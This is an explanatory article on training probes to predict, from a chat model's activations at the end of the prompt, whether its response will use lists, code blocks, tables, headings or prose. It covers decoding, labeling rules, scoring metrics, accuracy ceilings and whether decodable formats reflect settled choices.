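# Probing a Language Model's Choice of Lists, Code Blocks, Headings or Prose Before It Writes Them

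## How a formatted response is produced and how a probe reads it

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. The output format of a response is its visible structure, such as a bulleted list, numbered steps, a code block, a table, headed sections or plain prose. Some users ask for a particular format, but many requests don't specify one, and the model's computation then determines the format.

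A request such as "Compare Python and JavaScript" leaves the format of the response open. A model may answer with a table that has one column for each language. On another run, the same model may write bullets on typing, speed and typical uses, or three paragraphs of unformatted prose. While the model processes the request, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, which anyone with access to its internals can record before it writes the first word of the response. To test whether activations contain information such as the upcoming format, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a chosen label from recorded activations. The model itself stays frozen during this training.

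### Tokens and decoding

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. A decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. If "all" is added, the probability of "the" coming next rises to 0.77. This repeats until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. The procedure does not require a plan for the whole response.

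Two decoding rules matter here, and Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of lecture notes on text generation, defines both. Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ for the response tokens so far. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step:

yₜ = argmax over w of p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Sampling draws yₜ at random from the same distribution. Most chat services sample, usually after adjusting the distribution with a temperature T. If the model gives token i the raw score zᵢ (its logit), then, in the formula that Sebastian Raschka sets out,

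pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and one above 1 flattens the distribution. In an invented example, a response to the Python request could open with a table bar (probability 0.5), a bullet mark (0.3) or the word "Both" (0.2). At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Another common adjustment, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Applied to the original probabilities, a threshold of 0.75 removes "Both" and raises the bar to 0.625 and the bullet to 0.375.

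The decoding rule limits how accurately a probe can predict the format. Under greedy decoding, each prompt normally has one response and so one format, although according to the Columbia notes, small differences in low-precision arithmetic can change the output when a model runs on a large distributed system. Under sampling, the random draw happens after the model has processed the prompt, so the same activations can lead to a table in one run and bullets in another. If a prompt leads to a table six times in ten, a probe on those activations can predict the right format at most six times in ten on average.

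### Formatting as ordinary text

A chat model has no separate channel for layout. It writes markdown, a convention in which ordinary characters stand for structure: a hyphen or asterisk at the start of a line for a bullet, a number sign for a heading, three backticks for the edge of a code block, vertical bars for the columns of a table. The chat window turns these characters into layout after the model has written them. A table comparing the two languages leaves the model in this form:

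```
| Feature | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | indentation | braces |
```

A list therefore begins when the model writes a bullet mark, which it chooses from the same vocabulary and by the same decoding rule as any word. A formatting token is a token that makes a format visible, such as a bullet mark, and the format onset is the position of the first formatting token in a response.

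The onset often comes after the first token. *Llama 3.1*, Meta's documentation for a family of open-weight models, includes a sample response that opens with "The top 5 trending songs on Spotify are:", followed by a blank line, then "1." and the first title. The opening word "The" could just as well have begun a paragraph. Predicting only the next token therefore reveals little about the format of such a response. A probe is interesting when the activations contain more information about the format than that prediction does.

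### The prompt, token by token

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text from a very large corpus. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because its training text contains both patterns.

Instruction tuning further trains a base model on requests paired with good responses. Developers often follow it with training on human or model preferences between responses.

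A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to set the model's role, tone and rules. Users normally do not see it.

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens, shows where each message starts and who wrote it. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains, templates differ even between models with a common origin: Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model and use different markers. For Llama 3.1, the Python request looks like this, in order:

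1. a marker for the beginning of the text;
2. a header, made of an opening marker, the word "system", a closing marker and a blank line;
3. the system prompt, which in Meta's example gives two dates and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", followed by an end-of-turn marker;
4. a second header with the word "user", then "Compare Python and JavaScript" and another end-of-turn marker;
5. a third header, with the word "assistant", and its blank line.

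A Llama 3 prompt always ends with the assistant header, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Hugging Face warns that without this header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

The end-of-prompt state is the set of activations at the last token of the prompt, where the prompt includes the template tokens. The model predicts the first token of its response from this state. Meta requires the template's line breaks in the prompt, so a Llama 3.1 prompt ends with the blank line after the assistant header rather than with anything the user typed. A base model's prompt is just a beginning marker followed by the text, so its last token is whatever ends the text, often a question mark or a full stop. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can therefore mean comparing activations at two different kinds of token, unless the researchers give both models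 the same template.

### Layers and the residual stream

Inside the model, every token position has its own vector of numbers, and a stack of layers updates it. *Gaperon*, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has the Llama architecture, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there:

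h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + (attention output of layer l) + (feed-forward output of layer l)

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the residual stream vector at any layer as the running sum of all contributions up to that point. After the final layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the current position into one logit for each vocabulary entry, and the decoding rule selects the next token from these logits. A probe uses the same vector, usually from an earlier layer, to predict something other than the next token.

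In these models, each position can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. Only the last prompt token can attend to the entire prompt, so it is the natural place to look for a format choice that depends on the whole request. The template ends every Llama 3.1 prompt with the same token, so the vector at that position starts out identical for every request. Any difference between requests that a probe later detects there must have come through attention.

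The model predicts only the first response token from the end-of-prompt state alone, though. When it has written a lead-in sentence and reaches a point where a bullet mark could go, it can attend to the request again as well as to the lead-in, so it could in principle leave the format unresolved until then.

### Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer

To build a probe for output format, a researcher runs the model on many prompts and stores the end-of-prompt state from one or more layers. The model then writes its responses, and a fixed rule labels each one, for example as "table" or "prose". The researcher trains the probe on the pairs of states and labels, not on the responses themselves. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure for properties such as response length. It used greedy decoding, so each prompt had a single response to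 label.

The simplest probe is linear. For a state h it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where p contains one probability for each format. W is a matrix with one row per format, and b holds one constant per format. Each row of W acts as a direction in activation space: the further h extends along the "table" direction, the higher the score for "table". The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that they become probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, define linear probes by the same expression, Wh + b, and Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, train probes of this form to predict the rhyme word at the end of a line that the model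 has yet to write.

With six formats and 4,096 dimensions, such a probe has 24,582 adjustable numbers, far more than the number of examples in many studies. Its score on the training data is therefore nearly useless as evidence, because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can split a thousand points in almost any way, even to match labels assigned by coin flip. A probe has to be judged on held-out data, meaning prompts that played no part in training. Ma and Rui train on 1,000 items and hold out 200, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Dong and colleagues divide their data 60:20:20. They fit probes on the largest share, use the next to choose the layer and the size of the probe, and report scores on the remainder. The three-way division matters because a researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best one has, in effect, trained on the data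 used to choose it. A property is decodable when a probe predicts it on held-out data better than a stated baseline.

Dong and colleagues' probes are not linear. They place a hidden layer between the state and the prediction:

p = softmax(W₂ · max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The max(0, ·) step, known as ReLU, sets negative values to zero. It lets the probe combine features in ways that a linear probe, which can only weight and add them, cannot. Suppose one direction in h encodes whether the request compares two things, another encodes whether it concerns code, and the model produces a table when exactly one of these is true. A probe with two hidden units can capture that rule, but no linear probe can.

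A nonlinear probe can combine information from the activations itself, so its success doesn't show whether the model had already combined it. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which predicts how many tokens of a response remain, avoids this problem by using a single linear layer. Its accuracy shows that the signal is linearly available and that the probe did not have to compute it. However, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in some other arrangement, so its failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

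### Scores for a probe

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. If 70 of 100 held-out responses are prose, 20 are bulleted lists and 10 are tables, a predictor that ignores the activations and always answers "prose" reaches 70% accuracy. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be poor on this set, but very good on a set with six equally common formats.

F1 looks at one format at a time. Say a probe labels 12 responses as tables and is right about 8 of them. Its precision, the share of its "table" labels that are correct, is 8/12. Its recall, the share of real tables that it found, is 8/10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which in the notation of scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the manual of a standard Python library, comes to

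F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

with TP the true positives (8), FP the false positives (4) and FN the false negatives (2). The result is about 0.73. Averaging F1 over the formats with equal weight (macro-F1) exposes the predictor that always answers "prose": it scores 0.82 on prose and zero on everything else, for an average of 0.27. Dong and colleagues balanced their classes strictly, and in their setup accuracy and F1 agree.

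AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cut-off between "table" and "not a table". Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The imagined set has 900 pairs of one table and one other response, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the probe gives the table the higher "table" score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe can have a high AUROC but poor accuracy if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

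For labels that are quantities, such as the length of a response or the number of bullets in it, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. The fraction compares the probe's squared error with the squared error of always predicting the mean. Despite its name, R² is negative when the probe does worse than the mean. In scikit-learn's *r2_score* example, the true values are 1, 2 and 3. Predicting 2 every time gives an R² of 0. Predicting 3, 2 and 1 gives a squared error of 8, compared with 2 for the mean, so R² is −3. Negative values occur in practice when a probe is tested on prompts unlike those it was trained on, for instance when a probe that has learned the typical length of chat responses is applied to much shorter ones. R² also depends on the spread of the true values, so the same average error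 gives a higher score on a set that mixes one-line and thousand-word responses than on a set of uniform length.

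## What counts as choosing a format

Accuracy, F1 and the other scores compare a probe's predictions with labels, which come from a rule that sorts responses into formats. The same response can count as a list under one rule and as headed sections or prose under another, so researchers have to choose the rule before they train the probe.

The request also has to leave the format open. If a user asks for a table and gets one, a probe that predicts the table may have detected only the instruction. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models follow formatting instructions, used GPT-5.4 to remove explicit formatting requirements from the public questions it collected. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-Mini to do the same before comparing the responses of 18 models. But some requests fix the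 format without naming it, such as "Write a Python function that reverses a string", which will nearly always lead to code.

### Rules a program can apply

The syntax of markdown supplies workable rules for six formats:

| Format | Rule |
|---|---|
| Bulleted list | A line starts with a hyphen, asterisk or plus sign, then a space |
| Numbered steps | A line starts with a number, a full stop or closing bracket, then a space |
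| Code block | A line starts with three backticks, and the block runs to the closing fence |
| Table | A separator row of hyphens and bars follows a row of cells |
| Headed sections | A line starts with one to six number signs, then a space |
| Plain prose | None of the above occurs anywhere in the response |

A program should set code blocks aside before it looks for other formatting, because a Python comment starts with a number sign and a space, just like a heading. Qiu and colleagues ran a markdown parser over each response and recorded whether it contained at least one heading and at least one list item. They also searched outside the code for bullet-like lines that the parser misses.

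Nested code fences can also cause miscounts. A model that writes a markdown file for the user may put fenced code inside an outer fence. If both fences use three backticks, the end of the inner block closes the outer one, and the program counts any headings and lists in the rest of the file as the response's own. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of such boundary failures, cites bug reports about nested code blocks in software from OpenAI and Open WebUI.

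Other cases depend on what the researcher wants to measure. One bold phrase in a paragraph leaves the layout unchanged, so the response is still prose. A bold or plain phrase alone on its line is harder to classify, since readers may take it for a heading. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) uses an AI judge instructed to count a phrase as a heading only if it has a number sign or an underline. Gao and colleagues' definition also covers "section labels", and their two AI judges accepted the words "Facts" and "Issue", each on its own line, as headings.

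A looser definition like this one requires judgement, and AI judges do not always agree. Gao and colleagues used two AI judges, which gave the same verdict on 87.7% of 150,000 questions about whether a response met a formatting constraint. In one case, the judges disagreed over whether a short answer contained one parenthetical note or two.

Code without a fence fails the strict rule, and a program will classify it as prose, or as headed sections if it contains # comments. One constraint in *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, requires both triple backticks and a named programming language. Gao and colleagues also accept "standalone" code. They describe a comparison with named columns and a row for each object, but no separator row. Anyone reading the raw text would recognise a table, but a chat window would probably not display one. For a study of what the model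 was producing, it makes sense to count such near misses separately rather than as prose.

Paragraphs that begin "First" and "Second" order their points like a list but lack its layout, so they count as prose under the rules above. Gao and colleagues leave this kind of enumeration out of their catalogue of 66 formatting features. A response with a sentence of prose before a list counts as a list, with its format onset after that sentence.

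### Three labels for one response

Many responses combine several formats, and there are three common-sense ways to label them. One is to take the format of the first formatting token. Another is to take the dominant format, meaning the one that covers the largest share of non-blank lines. The last is to record the presence or absence of each element separately, which gives every response several yes-or-no labels. They often disagree:

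| Response | First formatting token | Dominant format | Elements present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three paragraphs, one bold phrase | None | Prose | None |
| A heading, then five bullets | Heading sign | Bulleted list | Heading, bullets |
| Twelve lines of code, no fence or comments | None | Prose | None |
| "First... Second..." in two paragraphs | None | Prose | None |
| One sentence, then five bullets | Bullet mark | Bulleted list | Bullets |
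| A heading, two bullets, then a long code block | Heading sign | Code block | Heading, bullets, code |

The first formatting token has a definite position, so a researcher can measure how far ahead of it a probe can predict the format. A label based on this token also stays the same if a length limit cuts the response short. But a heading followed by a table gets the same label as a heading followed by three paragraphs. The labeling program also has to read slightly past the token, since an asterisk may open a bullet or a bold phrase.

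The dominant format is the one that makes up most of the response, but which format that is can depend on whether lines or words are counted. A 120-word paragraph is usually a single line in markdown. If four bullets of five words each follow it, the response is 80% list by lines and 86% prose by words. Headings take up only one line per section, so they almost never make up most of the lines, and responses with headed sections need a separate label.

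Presence labels avoid the forced choice, and Qiu and colleagues have some evidence that these labels capture what readers notice. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity of form. Agreement on whether a list was present correlated with those ratings at 0.59, the highest of the study's 25 textual measures. Agreement on headings correlated at 0.39. The weakness of presence labels is that a long response has more opportunities to include at least one bullet or heading, so a probe for "contains a heading" may partly be a probe for length.

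### One prompt, several formats

All three labels describe a single response. When responses are sampled, a prompt has a probability distribution over formats, which researchers can estimate by generating many responses and counting how many use each format.

Suppose 20 responses to "Compare Python and JavaScript" give 14 lists, 5 prose answers and 1 table. The estimated probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Entropy measures how spread out they are:

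H(x) = −Σ p(f | x) log₂ p(f | x)

where x is the prompt and the sum runs over the formats f. The three terms are 0.36, 0.50 and 0.22, for a total of about 1.08 bits. A prompt that always led to the same format would have an entropy of 0, and one that led to six formats equally often would have 2.58 bits.

If these proportions are the true probabilities, no predictor that sees only the prompt can expect more than 70% accuracy on fresh samples. Its best strategy is to guess "list" every time, and it will be wrong whenever the random draw leads elsewhere. The same limit applies to a probe on the end-of-prompt state. Over a whole set of prompts, the ceiling is the average of the largest format probability:

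A* = average over x of [ max over f of p(f | x) ]

For three prompts whose most likely formats have probabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, the ceiling on a probe's accuracy is 73%. An accuracy of 70% would be close to the best possible on these prompts, but mediocre on prompts with a ceiling of 95%.

The ceiling depends on how finely the rule divides the formats. If 8 of the 14 lists have bullets and 6 have numbers, a rule that separates the two lowers the ceiling for this prompt from 70% to 40% and raises the entropy to 1.77 bits, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

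Small samples also make the ceiling look too high. If a model writes lists and prose equally often, the true ceiling is 50%, but in a sample of 20 responses, whichever format happens to be more common will make up 59% on average. A researcher can avoid this by using half of the responses to find the most common format and the other half to measure how often it occurs.

Another option is to train the probe on the proportions themselves, so that its target for the Python prompt is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 instead of a single format. The probe's cross-entropy loss on this prompt then cannot fall below the entropy of those proportions, which is 1.08 bits.

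Qiu and colleagues' data give an idea of how accurately a probe could predict presence labels at best. They sampled at least 30 usable responses from each model to each of 279 open-ended prompts, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Two responses by the same model to the same prompt differed in whether they contained a list 7.2% of the time, and in whether they contained a heading 8.0% of the time.

These rates limit how accurate a probe can be. If a response contains a list with probability p, two responses to the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the best guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. For lists, an average disagreement of 7.2% gives an accuracy ceiling of 96.3% if every prompt is slightly uncertain, or 92.8% if a few prompts produce a list half the time and the rest are certain. For headings, the range is 92.0% to 95.8%. So on prompts like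 these, randomness in decoding would account for only a small part of a probe's errors about whether a list or heading will appear. The ceiling for picking one format out of six would be lower.

In 36.8% of pairs drawn from the whole collection, regardless of prompt and model, one response used lists and the other didn't. At that rate, always guessing the same answer would be right for about 76% of responses, so a probe could improve on it by roughly 20 percentage points.

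### Formatting habits and the source of the labels

Different models format their responses to the same prompts differently. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how distinctive these habits are. They kept six markdown elements of each response: bold text, italic text, headers, enumeration, bullet points and code blocks. They replaced all other text with "xxx" and trained a classifier to identify the model from what remained. They used 10,000 responses per model for training and 1,000 for validation.

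| Models | Chance | Markdown elements only | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 73.1% | 97.1% |
| Four smaller instruction-tuned models | 25% | 77.7% | 96.3% |
| The base versions of those four | 25% | 38.5% | 87.3% |

Claude wrote many responses without bold text or headers, while ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each numbered item. Gemini used more italics than the other chat models.

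Sun and colleagues think the base models were harder to tell apart because they mostly write plain text. But the chat and instruction-tuned models responded to conversational requests, while the base models continued passages of web text, which call for lists and headers much less often. The gap between 77.7% and 38.5% reflects the prompts as well as the training, so the role of training in forming these habits needs separate evidence.

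In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same task, writing ten essays of about 1,000 words. The base model used more markdown, with 28 headings, bullets, bold phrases and numbered items in total, compared with 5 for the tuned model. With so few essays, this is weak evidence. In a separate run in the same study, the tuned model's rate was more than three times as high.

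In Freeburg's main counts, current and recent models differed widely in how much markdown they used in 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 6.27 markdown features per 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4 used 6.15, Claude Opus 4.6 used 0.96, and GPT-5.4 used none. Essays invite prose, so these rates are weak evidence about other requests. Gao and colleagues asked ten models a more varied set of 910 questions and counted a much wider range of features, including closing summaries and calls to action as well as markdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest, at 8.1 per response, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the most, at 12.8.

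A probe's labels must come from the probed model's own responses, because models differ in the formats they choose. In Qiu and colleagues' data, two models responding to the same prompt disagreed about including a list 16.1% of the time, compared with 7.2% for two responses from one model. For headings, the figures were 40.4% and 8.0%. If a researcher recorded one model's activations but took the heading labels from another model's responses, about two in five labels could be wrong.

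The probe might still score well on such labels. The activations contain information about the topic and type of the request, and the probe could learn from this which requests lead the other model to use headings. Its accuracy would then not measure how well it predicts what the probed model was going to do. Even a different version of the same model can be a poor source of labels. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a "preview" model version that uses more tables, headings and lists than the "stable" one.

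The settings have to match as well, including the system prompt, the chat template and the decoding rule. Greedy decoding gives each prompt a single label, which removes the ceiling, but that label may not be the format the model produces most often under sampling. Suppose a model starts its response with "Here" 40% of the time, "Python" 35% and "Both" 25%, and that "Here" always leads to a list while the other two always lead to prose. Greedy decoding picks "Here" and produces a list every time, although 60% of sampled responses are prose. A single sampled response doesn't show how often the model would use that format either, as Gao and colleagues note about their baseline of one unconstrained response per model and question.

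## When a readable format is a settled one

Suppose the labels are right and a probe on the end-of-prompt state predicts the format of 90% of held-out responses. Concluding that the model had already chosen each format by the end of the prompt requires several further assumptions, and experiments on rhymes and on answers to questions show that these assumptions can fail.

### Four claims

Someone who says that a format was "already there" before the response may mean any of four things:

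1. The format is predictable from the prompt. A person or program that sees only the text of the request can forecast it.
2. The format is decodable from an activation. A probe on that activation beats its baseline on held-out prompts.
3. The model is committed to the format. That format is very likely to follow, and it stays likely under resampling and small, irrelevant changes to the prompt.
4. The activation causes the format. Replacing the activation with one from a run that led to another format would change the response's format.

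None of these guarantees the next. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B puzzles from DecisionDepth, a synthetic reasoning task with several candidate answers. Each puzzle determines its answer, so anyone who solves it can predict what a competent model will say. After writing out its reasoning, the model was right in 98.7% of 1,040 responses. Yet a probe at the end of the prompt recovered this predictable answer only 17.8% of the time, about the same as guessing (18.0%).

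A property can also be decodable while the model is still undecided. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.2 3B as it reasoned through multiple-choice maths questions. At each token, they resampled the rest of the response many times and recorded how often each final answer came up. A linear probe on the activation at that token predicted these proportions with an average error of 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. Always assigning 100% probability to the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Where several answers were still possible, the probe had to predict how often each came up to be accurate. The held-out tokens came from the same ten questions as the training tokens, so the probe may do worse on new questions.

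The rhyming couplets that Ma and Rui studied show that a model's choice can be settled even when the activation a probe reads has little effect on it. If the first line ends in "fright", the rhyme sound is settled before the second line begins, at least for a model that rhymes reliably. A probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. But replacing that activation with one from a different couplet had almost no effect on the rhyme, because both models kept drawing on the last word of the first line. Of the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the activation at the line break.

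Showing that an activation affects the format doesn't show that the model has settled on one, either. When Zur and colleagues pushed the activations toward a chosen answer, they tended to succeed more often at tokens where the model could still have reached that answer. An activation may likewise have the most influence on the format before the model has settled on one.

### From a good score to a commitment

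The argument from a successful probe to a committed model has five premises:

1. The probe's score would hold for requests in general.
2. The score reflects something the model has worked out, beyond what the prompt makes obvious.
3. The probe detects the format of the response and not just the next token.
4. The information is there because the model has selected a format.
5. A selected format stays selected until it appears.

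If all five are true, the model is committed. There are reasons to doubt each of them.

A probe may not generalise, because it can learn the peculiarities of the prompts it was trained on. If most of the list-producing requests come from one website, the probe may detect the website's style. Ma and Rui raise this worry about their own couplets, which another language model wrote, and note that such biases are hard to detect. Testing the probe on prompts from a different source partly addresses the problem.

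Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the response, including its format. A second copy of the model could therefore predict the format perfectly from the text alone. The model also computes the end-of-prompt state from the prompt, so that state can't contain information about the format that the prompt lacks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that the representation of a sentence in BERT, an earlier language model, can't provide more information about a label than the sentence does. A probe can therefore show that the model has worked out the format only in the sense that the information has become easier to extract.

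Text baselines show how well a simple predictor can do with the prompt's words, which we need to know to judge how much easier a representation makes the prediction. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue against merely comparing the scores of two separate predictors. They measure how much a representation adds for a predictor that already has the baseline's information.

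The phrase "a function of the prompt" also applies only when the software and hardware are fixed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a greedy run of Qwen3-8B in which the same prompt gave a different response from token 58 onward when it was run in a batch of eight. Batches of 32 and 128 caused no change. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that greedy outputs can differ between two common 16-bit number formats on identical hardware. Researchers therefore have to use the same batch size and number format when they record activations and when they generate labels.

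If a response to "Write a Python function that reverses a string" opens with a code fence, the final layer must encode the fence, and anyone can recover it without training a probe by applying the model's unembedding matrix. Decoding "code block" from this state therefore doesn't show that the model has planned beyond the next token. The model may well be committed to a code block, but its next-token probabilities already reveal that. The same is true of a response that opens with a table bar or a heading sign.

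A model's activations can carry information about its upcoming format simply because that information helps predict the next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations might carry information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, a feature that marks a request for several alternatives could make "Here are" a likely opening and also predict a list. A probe would find that feature whether or not the model had selected a format.

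To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained models without any incentive to prepare for later tokens. Models the size of GPT-2 lost little performance, which suggests breadcrumbs. The loss grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, so preparation is more plausible in large chat models.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers another explanation. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it needs in one place can also appear where it has no immediate use. Format information that matters at the start of a line could therefore appear at the end of the prompt.

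A readable format is settled if it doesn't change before it appears. The best evidence for such early commitment comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five models on four tasks with two possible answers, and probed for the answer at the last token before the written reasoning began. On three of the tasks, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for nearly every model. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer.

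But when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms, even though the probes' AUROC on that task was between 0.988 and 1.000. A misleading argument isn't a small, irrelevant change, so these answers may still count as commitments under the definition above. Later text could still override them, though, and Cox and colleagues treat that as a separate question from whether an answer forms early.

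*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a small case in which the final answer differed from the one that seemed readable beforehand. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-8B nearly always said to walk, which leaves the car at home. For six responses that correctly ended in "drive", Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to interpret Qwen3-8B's state just before the answer. In five of the six, the second model predicted "walk". This is weak evidence, because there were only six responses and the second model was sensitive to how questions were worded.

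### Two targets at one position

Even when a response opens with ordinary words, its activations carry information about the next token. Han and colleagues developed *emission-controlled dual-target probing* to separate this from information about the eventual outcome. Their study concerns answers, not formats, but it addresses the problem more directly than the other work described here.

A model working through a DecisionDepth puzzle often names wrong candidates before it reaches the right one. The researchers took the activation at the token just before the first wrong name, using only responses that ended correctly and had not yet mentioned the right answer. They trained two probes of the same design on these activations, one to predict the next candidate named (M) and the other to predict the final answer (F). The two targets always differed, so a probe that detected only the upcoming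 name would succeed on M and fail on F.

The targets also have different guessing rates. With K candidates, a random guess at F is right with probability 1/K. M is never the right answer, so a probe that had merely learned to avoid the right answer could reach 1/(K − 1). The emission gap subtracts each rate, averaged over the puzzles:

Δ_emit = [Acc(M) − E[1/(K − 1)]] − [Acc(F) − E[1/K]]

A large positive gap means that the activation reveals the next name much better than the final answer. The guessing rates are in brackets:

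| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The accuracies are medians over three training runs, so the differences between them don't always match the gaps exactly. The logical deduction result is weaker evidence because only 61 positions met the original conditions, so the researchers instead used a set that could include positions after the right answer had appeared.

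The final-answer probe did not beat guessing in any of the three cases by the margin that Han and colleagues had set in advance. Its accuracy rose only near the point where the model wrote its conclusion. On DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, it was down to 38.9%.

The pattern appeared from layer 20 onward, not just at the last of the model's 32 layers, where the activation has to encode the next token. In these layers, the probe predicted the next name with at least 90% accuracy, while its accuracy on the final answer stayed near the guessing rate. At layer 16, neither target was readable.

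#### Planted signals

A low score could also mean that the probe was too weak to find the answer. To check, Han and colleagues added a known signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, its accuracy was 22.1% with no added signal, 24.9% with about a thirtieth of the full signal, 31.7% with a tenth and 97.5% with all of it. So the probe could detect even a faint signal of this kind. But the model might still encode the answer in a different form that the probe would miss, and on the logical deduction task the probe failed to detect the added signal at a tenth of its strength.

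#### A result in the other direction

Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The probe could now use all the preceding activations, and the researchers tested it at points throughout the model's reasoning where the next option letter differed from the final answer. At layer 22, the probe's accuracy beat the baseline by 23.0 percentage points for the next letter and by 62.8 points for the final answer.

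The final-answer probe seems to have tracked the model's own choice. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. It also beat its baseline by 40.2 points before the model had mentioned any option letter. However, the two main scores aren't strictly comparable, because the final answer is constant throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing.

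The model, task, positions and probe design all differed from the DecisionDepth experiments. Han and colleagues tried to find out which difference mattered by testing two models on both tasks with the same method, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. They rightly don't treat this failure as evidence that the information was missing. The imminent-emission signal dominates in some settings but not others, so researchers need to measure it in the setting they are studying.

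#### The failed interventions

The study also tried to find out what the activations cause. To check their method, the researchers first steered the model toward a different answer just as it was about to write one. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the steering experiment.

In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. They acknowledge that the first result is nearly inevitable, because an activation just before a name has to carry what the model needs to write it. They also didn't set a limit in advance for what would count as "no effect" on the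 final answer.

### Adapting the design to formats

This test adapts Han and colleagues' design, which they did not test on formats. It uses responses that open with a lead-in such as "Sure, here are three ways" and continue as numbered steps, bullets, headed sections or prose. From the model's state at the end of the prompt, one probe predicts the next token, such as "Sure", and another predicts the later format. Neither target is evenly distributed, so the baseline for each should be the share of its most common value.

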